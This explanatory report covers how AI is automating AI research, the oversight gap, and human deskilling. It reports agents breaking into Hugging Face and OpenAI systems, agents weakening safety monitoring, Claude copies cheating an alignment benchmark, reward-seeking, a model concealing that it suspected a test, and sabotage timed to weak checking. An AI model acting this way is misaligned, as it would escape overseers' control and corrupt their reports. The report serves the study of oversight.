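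AI can already make some research choices well. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on standard tests, sometimes more accurately than human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic, Claude's developer, compared the model's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. In both tests somebody had already set the problem, so neither measured how well AI would decide what a laboratory should study next year.

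AI now writes most of the code that researchers need to test their ideas, but somebody still has to say what the code is for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Similarly, an Apollo commander could choose the landing spot during the approach and let the computer fly there. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. The users in the study came from many occupations, so the pattern may differ among AI researchers.

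Running a large experiment means spreading it over many machines and watching for trouble. OpenAI's agents do especially well at monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs, compared with 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Giving machines this job makes sense because people are bad at watching for rare faults. But at that rate, about one monitoring job in five still fails or needs a person, and the person has to find out when that happens.

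AI also helps analyse results by drawing graphs and looking for patterns across experiments. When an experiment breaks, OpenAI's researchers increasingly ask an agent instead of a colleague. Several teams that held office hours for such problems reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. Asking an agent saves time, but experienced staff may also have learned from office hours what was going wrong in other people's work.

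### The power to stop

People at OpenAI used their power to stop some AI training in July 2026. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says the break-in lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI then discovered that agents had also compromised its research systems, and on 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

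OpenAI's staff had the authority to intervene and a working switch, but they learned of the problem only after the agents had acted. Tsibliev also lacked information he needed when he steered a cargo ship towards Mir without a speed reading.

A later restriction showed that a partial stop can leave the total amount of training almost unchanged. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research systems because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, whose share of the computing power rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop. The restriction may still have reduced the danger from Astra.

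### How companies measure automation

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported the share of its code that AI wrote. It had reported the share of its research that AI led in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. OpenAI's figures come from its September post and a November follow-up.

| Company and period | Figure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90 percent | Share of code contributions that Claude wrote |
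| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26 percent | Share of AI research and development work that Claude led under human supervision |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46 percent, up from 23 percent in March | Share of tasks that agents completed without human help, among those that would take a person two to four hours |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 35 percent, up from 13 percent in March | The same, for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours |
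| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 | Eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work |

The percentages measure different things, so Anthropic's 90 percent and OpenAI's 46 percent do not show that Anthropic is twice as automated. Figures for a single measure can also differ. In headlines about the same Anthropic report in June 2026, The Next Web put Claude's share of the code at 80 percent and The Decoder put it at over 90 percent. A share of code also doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

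AI systems produced some of the ratings too. Anthropic's own models made the judgments behind its 26 percent estimate, up from below 1 percent in February. For its September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A classifier might count a task as a success even if the result contains an error nobody has found.

OpenAI's agents still needed help from people, who stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September post. The company nevertheless considered that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still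 calls people central to AI development.

The most worrying figure for oversight is the amount of agent work. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 times as many hours as the staff worked. If researchers had spent all their working hours watching their agents, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. They would also have had to follow agents that write code much faster than people do, often several at once.

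### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's own figures are easier to trust if outsiders can check them. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusually wide access to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

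METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain about this estimate, and would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

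METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic. On a simple reading, the company would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from people working with AI. Even if people still make the key decisions, a committee that reviews the company's models every three months now has about twice as much progress to consider at each meeting.

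Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is reasonable because publishing a method for faster AI research could spread the acceleration. The public must still rely on METR's judgment, and METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable.

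Outsiders would have trouble detecting the acceleration in AI progress without access to data from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The data from unreleased models make that harder to believe.

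METR also reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

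A difference that small matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at that rate and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

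### The oversight gap

Faster research does not have to widen the oversight gap, which is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. According to Chan and colleagues, automation can change how much oversight is needed, how much people can provide, and how much they provide in practice.

| | Ways to narrow the gap | Ways to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight needed | AI makes fewer errors than people | AI makes more errors or produces more work to check, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision |
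| Capacity for oversight | Researchers have more free time, better AI tools for checking, and agents they can monitor continuously | Companies employ fewer researchers, those who remain do less hands-on work, and AI's results become harder to understand |
| Oversight achieved | Researchers spend the time they save on checking | Researchers let agents work unsupervised, check carelessly under time pressure, or skip reviews to save money |

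An invented example shows how these changes can combine. A team makes 100 changes to its code each week, and 20 of them need careful review. The team has time to review 15 but reviews only 12, which leaves a gap of eight unreviewed changes. Then it adopts AI agents, which make 400 changes a week. The agents are more reliable, so only one change in ten needs careful review, or 40 a week. With AI tools the team could now review 30, but under a deadline it reviews 20. The code is more reliable and the team does more reviewing, but the gap has grown from eight to 20.

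The team could avoid this by limiting its agents to the amount of work it can review, but it would then lose some of the speed it adopted them for. Chan and colleagues note a similar problem, which is that researchers may use the time AI saves to make models more capable, increasing the need for oversight.

Some recent evidence suggests that people's capacity to oversee AI research may be harder to maintain than the more hopeful possibilities imply. Many models write out their reasoning, which gives reviewers something to check besides the logs. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also found that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace reading models' written reasoning.

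### Measuring the human part

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Four of them bear most directly on what people still do.

One metric would record how researchers spend their time, using software to sort their screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI and reviewing its output. A company could then see whether the hours that AI saves go into checking. But an hour of approving code without reading it would look much like an hour of careful review, because the software could not measure how hard anyone was thinking. Researchers might also object to the tracking. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), includes a related section on where researchers allocate their time.

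Another metric measures AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power among teams or releasing a model. A survey would ask people making such a decision whether AI supplied the options, analysed the evidence or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. These questions expose a weakness in OpenAI's statement that people decide. NASA does not count choosing among options that a computer offers as manual control. By that standard, a research director who picks one of three plans written by an AI has less control than the signature on the decision suggests. Respondents may understate AI's role if they worry that it makes them look bad.

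Companies could also measure the defects that escape review by randomly sampling AI-written code, analyses of experiments and logs of monitored training runs. For each sample, they would record who or what reviewed it, which defects it had, how serious they were, and whether anyone found them during the review or only later. This is the most direct measure of the oversight gap, but it also takes the most effort. It misses defects that nobody ever finds, and checks designed for human mistakes may be worse at catching mistakes made by AI. If reviewers lose skill, they could find fewer defects, which would make the figures look better.

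The last of the four metrics is a list of what AI may do without approval. It would cover actions such as changing code in use, starting a training run or opening sensitive data, and give the level of human review that each requires. Mission Control similarly used rules to settle many decisions before a flight. But staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without checking them, so the review that actions get can differ from what the list requires.

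Agents may also misunderstand what they have permission to do. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. A written list of permissions helps only if something enforces it. An agent that can switch off the monitoring can also remove the evidence people would need to notice the problem.

Chan and colleagues think companies could start fairly easily with the time records, the decision surveys and the permission lists. They warn that many of their metrics show automation only after it has happened, when there may be less time to respond. They also want independent groups to check the results, because companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate how much they have automated. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that such checks are possible, but also that a company can keep much of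 the evidence from the public.

None of the four metrics tests whether researchers could still find a serious error themselves, but two of the proposed experiments come closer. In one, a company would instruct an AI to sabotage research in a closed test environment and count how often the company's oversight system caught the attempt, much as Apollo's simulation supervisors planted failures for flight controllers to find. That would test people and their AI tools together. The other would give the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and teams of both. Chan and colleagues propose it mainly to measure what AI can do, but a company could also repeat the people-only part with the same researchers each year to see whether they were getting worse.

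## Are people who work through AI losing the skill to check it?

No study has tracked AI researchers' oversight skill over time. The closest evidence comes from programmers, doctors and people who solved problems online for pay.

People who work through AI could become worse at checking it in several ways. Suppose three reviewers approve the same faulty change to a training program. Ruth used to find such faults easily but hasn't looked for one in two years. Owen has always had AI write his code and never learned to find them. Karim could find the fault in five minutes but approves the change without opening the file. Practice might restore Ruth's skill, but Owen has to learn it for the first time, and neither practice nor teaching helps if Karim doesn't look. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill the person once had, as in Ruth's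 case.

### Newcomers who never learn

The clearest evidence is about people in Owen's position. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned software engineers to work with or without an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the 52 engineers were mostly junior. All of them regularly used the programming language Python, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, mainly on finding errors, reading code and understanding how the library worked, which are the skills a person needs to check AI-written code.

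The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saved was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The engineers without AI made more mistakes, and Anthropic suggests that they learned to find errors by having to fix their own.

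Results varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| How the engineer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39 percent |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35 percent |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24 percent |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86 percent |
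| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68 percent |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65 percent |

These groups are tiny. The engineers also chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. Apart from the two people who scored 86 percent, the better users of AI only matched the engineers who worked without it. The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up over months of work. Still, Anthropic had little to gain from this result, since it sells a coding assistant.

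*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trials with easier tasks, on 1,222 people in all. In the first trial, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without AI, then three more without it. The group that started with AI solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent for the other group, and skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent.

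Part of that gap may have come from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and AI helped weak participants meet that cutoff. In the second trial they tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to 71 percent against 77. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by giving up and had less reason to keep trying than a researcher whose experiment has failed.

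AI may also help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better at colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They studied only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

### Experts who lose a skill

The most discussed evidence about experienced people also comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on their screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the AI was active on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors in the study had each done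 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In the three months before AI was introduced, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Other things besides AI also changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer growths to find. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no record of how long they looked. The drop remained after the researchers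 adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come in. The centres with the highest earlier rates also had the largest drops, and an unusually high rate tends to fall back by itself.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of changes that happen at the same time. Similar clinics that never used AI, observed over the same months, would have shown how much the rate would have fallen without it. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, more than on days without AI but less than before the system was introduced. A change in the patients would explain this pattern at least as well as a loss of skill.

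*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* mentions another objection, that the study's other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, much like the main result, and the decline narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but doctors found only about six per 100 examinations, too few to reveal a modest decline.

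A later study found no lasting harm. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI and in 27.2 percent without it afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell back to 36.3 percent without it. Neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before. This study had no comparison group either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

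The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI's effect on unaided work may fade once doctors stop using it. If so, the Polish doctors still knew how to find adenomas but, like Karim, had got used to help and looked less carefully without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes skill loss as a documented effect of sustained AI use, which is more than the medical evidence supports.

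For AI developers, the evidence is self-reported. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Some feared that their skills were fading. One explained that engineers learn how a system works by solving hard problems by hand, which involves reading a lot of code that turns out not to matter, and that they learn less when Claude goes straight to the problem. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the same coding skills that people may lose by using it. One employee worried about being able to supervise Claude more than about being able to do the work alone.

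Others thought they were learning faster. Nobody tested either group, the answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond. More than half of those surveyed also said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work, so the survey describes an earlier stage than the one Anthropic reached in 2026. Confidence is also a poor substitute for a test. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people three times, treats falling confidence in their own problem-solving as a sign of lost skill, but people can also lose confidence by learning how much they don't know.

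### People who stop checking

We have more evidence about reviewers like Karim because open-source projects publish their reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who, over seven months, repeatedly reviewed changes written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. They also wrote 22 percent fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest.

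The AI's code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality. However, approval depended more on how many AI-written changes a person had already reviewed than on the date, which counts against a general improvement in the code. Yu and colleagues think reviewers became used to approving. Reviewers might also have learned to recognize safe changes, which would have left them with less to comment on.

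In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 125 of 200 reviewers reported checking AI-written code more deeply, for instance by running it or testing unusual cases. They may have overstated their care, but a count of review comments would miss any check that didn't lead to one.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied open-source projects from AI developers, which are probably the nearest public equivalent to the work inside a laboratory. By June 2026, human reviewers made 64 percent fewer comments per line on AI-assisted changes than on code in early 2024. The rate also fell by 54 percent on changes with no sign of AI use, though AI may have written some of those undetected. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. Reviewers were therefore writing roughly as many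 comments as before, but across almost three times as many lines. This suggests they were overloaded, whether or not they had lost any skill.

Often no person reviews AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the AI-written changes it studied on GitHub, a site for sharing code, received no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing on the others.

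Some researchers at leading companies also say they have mostly stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam thought researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research that AI models carry out. Each loss can worsen the other. Someone who stops reading code to save time also stops practising, and may later be unable to read it well when it matters.

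### Would the loss matter?

Some engineers at Anthropic think it is acceptable to lose these skills. One admitted that theirs were fading but said the skills could come back if needed, "and I just don't need them anymore". Others pointed out that programmers once had to manage a computer's memory by hand, until newer programming languages did it for them. Another engineer accepted the comparison but said that most programmers had lost a deep understanding of memory as a result. The comparison is also imperfect because the software that translates a programming language follows fixed rules, so programmers seldom need to check its output. An AI agent can misunderstand a request or cheat on a test, so somebody or something has to check its work.

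That checker could be another AI. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers. It cites a standard test of real software problems, on which the best AI systems' scores rose from under 2 percent to over 70 percent in about two years. AI has improved further since then. But the test measures whether an AI can fix problems people have already reported, and a reviewer has to notice problems nobody has reported. A high score also doesn't show that an AI reviewer would catch the mistakes a similar AI tends to make.

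The Polish study gives little support to the medical version of this argument. In reactions published by the Science Media Centre, one expert described a possible view as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but doctors working with AI found adenomas no more often than they had before it arrived. Losing a skill is harmless only if the person and the machine together do at least as well as the person once did alone.

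People may lose routine skills but gain better judgment. Several Anthropic engineers said they now thought more about what the code was for, or learned faster because they could try more ideas. This is plausible, since a researcher who sees the results of ten experiments a week gets more practice at choosing experiments than one who sees only one. However, a security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", and only an experienced person would recognise that danger. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that people acquire such unwritten expertise by doing research themselves. Today's senior engineers gained theirs before AI could do the work for them. We don't yet know whether someone can develop the same judgment by directing AI from the start.

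### What would settle the question

More surveys would not be enough to show whether AI use erodes people's skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews several that link heavier AI use to less critical thinking, but notes that they do not establish a decline. People who already think less critically may use AI more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies a wider gap in the evidence. Experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover far more people without showing what they learned.

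An AI company could fill much of this gap with a yearly test in which its researchers, working without AI, look for errors planted in code and experimental results. The errors would be new each year but similar in difficulty. Falling scores among experienced staff would show a loss like Ruth's. To detect Owen's problem, the company would compare new researchers' scores with those of earlier researchers at the same career stage. It could also plant harmless errors in everyday work. Someone who finds errors in the test but misses similar ones at work still has the skill but has stopped checking. To learn whether AI use causes any decline, the company would need to choose at random which researchers do part of their work without AI.

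Similar tests could show whether the loss matters. If AI reviewers catch as many planted errors alone as they do with people, losing the skill does little harm, at least for errors of that kind. If people's judgment improves as they use AI, researchers who direct many agents should get better at predicting which experiments will succeed, even as their scores for finding errors in code fall.

These comparisons need a starting point, but Bodkin and colleagues found that no leading AI company publishes measures of how well its staff understand what AI produces. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the easiest failure to see, because people do worse on tests they used to pass. AI researchers have no earlier scores to compare. Many have already handed most of their coding to AI, so a first test now would miss any skill they have lost.

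## Where does the comparison between spacecraft and AI research break down?

Nobody has a record of how AI researchers' skills have changed, so the case for keeping them in practice rests partly on comparisons with other fields. The argument from spaceflight runs as follows:

1. Automation fails in ways its designers did not foresee.
2. Skilled people can notice and correct some of these failures.
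3. Their skill lasts only if they practise.
4. Therefore, AI developers should pay to keep people in practice.

The conclusion also depends on how much time practice takes from other work. Practice has to compare well with other protections, such as a second automatic checker or a pause until engineers fix a fault.

### Do the premises hold?

AI systems that carry out research already fail in ways nobody planned for. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude worked on a problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They looked for ways for a weak AI model to train a stronger one. A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than the weak one and 1 if the strong model reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about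 $18,000.

Some of Claude's methods were cheats. In a maths task, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to pick that answer. In a task about judging whether code worked, a copy ran the code and read off the result. The human researchers found and disqualified these cheats, which supports the claim that skilled people can catch some failures. However, they had chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

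*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are likely to miss more errors in research done by AI than in research done by humans. An AI trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that a person would not. For example, when testing a model, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, rely mostly on reasoning rather than measurement. If they are right, experience of checking colleagues' work will only partly prepare someone to check an AI's.

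The claim that skill fades is less certain for experienced AI researchers than for pilots, because nobody has tested the researchers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why a company might let its people's checking skill decline. In the model, people and an automatic checker look for the same errors. While the checker works, improving it leaves fewer errors for a skilled person to catch, so the company saves money by cutting practice. If the checker then breaks down, the people are less able to replace it.

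| | Company with a weaker checker | Company with a stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8 percent | 99.3 percent |
| Errors caught when the checker first fails | 75.0 percent | 21.5 percent |
| Errors caught ten periods later, after retraining | 77.8 percent | 71.5 percent |
| Errors missed over the long run | 15.0 percent | 8.8 percent |

These numbers depend on values that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. The model also assumes that unused skill fades, so it cannot be evidence for that claim. The last row is still important because it means cutting practice can be sensible even for a company that bears all the harm from its errors. The case for practice is strongest where a single missed error would be disastrous. In the model, the company with the stronger checker could always catch at least half of the errors by spending about 15 percent more.

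### A machine that keeps changing

Shuttle commanders could practise for years in aircraft that imitated one vehicle, but AI researchers oversee models that their companies replace every few months. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months and that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months. Together, these trends double developers' effective computing power about every 3.7 months (1/(1/7 + 1/8)).

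Someone who has learned one model's typical mistakes may find that the next model makes different ones. Engineers also understand a spacecraft or a reactor much better than anyone understands an AI model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that nuclear operators earn their certificates on systems with well-understood principles, whereas nobody can yet predict an AI model's behaviour by reading its code.

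The rapid change in AI affects what people should practise more than whether they should practise at all. Gan and Gan list errors that would spoil an experiment whichever AI ran it, such as using the wrong statistical test or letting test questions leak into the training data. Practice at finding these errors would stay useful longer than familiarity with one model. Training can be too narrow even when the technology is stable, as happened with the crew of Soyuz 25.

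### Overseers who may fall behind

Apollo commanders could land about as well as their computer, so practice kept them useful as a backup. But AI may come to do research that no human expert can follow. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith imagines a large team of average online workers who have to judge a new piece of string theory. Dividing the task into small questions, or letting the team hear AIs debate the theory, might not help much. Human physicists could be in the same position if AI produced superhuman string theory.

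Practice can preserve an expert's ability but cannot raise it to a level that no human has reached. The lesson from spaceflight therefore applies less as AI improves.

For now, people can still find faults in research that they could not have done as well themselves. Claude far outscored the human researchers, but Anthropic's researchers still caught it cheating. They also tried its best method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no statistically significant improvement. Similarly, Apollo's computer was better than a person at removing sideways motion in dust, but an astronaut still had to look for boulders.

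### Automation with aims of its own

The docking system Igla nearly drove Soyuz 15 into a space station because it was responding to a wrong distance reading. It had no goal that a crash would serve, and it did not hide the fault.

AI models can learn aims that their developers did not intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite the example of an AI agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. In their own experiment, they taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

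A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model said it suspected a test in about 1 percent of transcripts, while measurements of its internal activity showed signs of suspicion in 29 percent.

If an AI had hidden aims, human checking would be more important and more difficult. Carlsmith notes that a code review may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that an employee is trying to hide. An AI bent on sabotage could also wait until checking is weak. In Gan and Gan's example, the company with the stronger checker misses 8.8 percent of errors on average but 78.5 percent just after the checker fails.

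Overseers of automated AI research would need practice at detecting deliberate concealment, which spacecraft crews never needed. The closest equivalent in spaceflight was the work of Apollo's simulation supervisors, who planted failures in rehearsals.

### Errors without an alarm

In a flight emergency, the crew usually learns within seconds or hours that something is wrong. A research error can go unnoticed for months.

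Reviewers look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). If developers reward a model partly for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to leave suspicious thoughts out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic accidentally did this in about 8 percent of training episodes for Mythos Preview. The same technical error had affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI reported a similar mistake in several of its models, though it found no clear sign that their reasoning had become harder to monitor.

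Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimates that a few hours' work would have revealed Anthropic's error in the earlier models. Somebody who knew what to look for could have inspected 100 random samples of what the training system was grading. If 8 percent of samples were faulty, the chance of finding none would be 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so the same check would have had less than a 1 percent chance of finding even one.

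When errors develop slowly, researchers have time to think, so they rarely need the fast, practised reactions of a shuttle commander near the runway. They can also often stop work, whereas a shuttle in its final descent could not delay its landing. Gan and Gan write that a company may need only a small reserve of human skill, or none, if it can safely delay a decision or suspend the service.

But a company can pause only after somebody suspects a problem, so hidden errors make routine checking more important and emergency training less so. Redwood guesses that Anthropic's error persisted because many groups were building training environments and nobody was responsible for checking them all. If so, more practice would not have helped unless somebody had also been assigned to check the environments.

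### Who bears the risk, and who judges it?

Astronauts had reason to take oversight seriously because their own lives were at risk. An AI researcher who approves a faulty experiment is rarely in immediate danger, and people outside the company may bear much of the harm. Gan and Gan consider a company with a checker of middling quality. If the company bears all the harm from its errors, it keeps enough skill to catch 50 percent of them when the checker first fails. If it bears only 30 percent of the harm, it catches 23 percent of them. Practice is then worth more to society than to the company that pays for it, which strengthens the case for outside pressure.

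However, people can oversee a system well without being in danger themselves. Mission Control's staff were safe on the ground, but each knew which system they were responsible for and whose lives depended on it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

NASA can also refuse to certify a contractor's spacecraft, while AI companies largely judge their own models. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an opinion piece, argues that Apollo succeeded partly because the company that built a system was not its only evaluator. Anthropic, by contrast, was under time pressure and used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating the model itself.

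The piece exaggerates the difference between the two space programmes. It claims the Soviets did not stop after their failures, but they flew no crew on Soyuz for 18 months after Komarov's death. Its account of Challenger also shows that NASA could judge risk poorly. Seals in the shuttle's boosters had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to accept the damage. They put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Challenger broke up in 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

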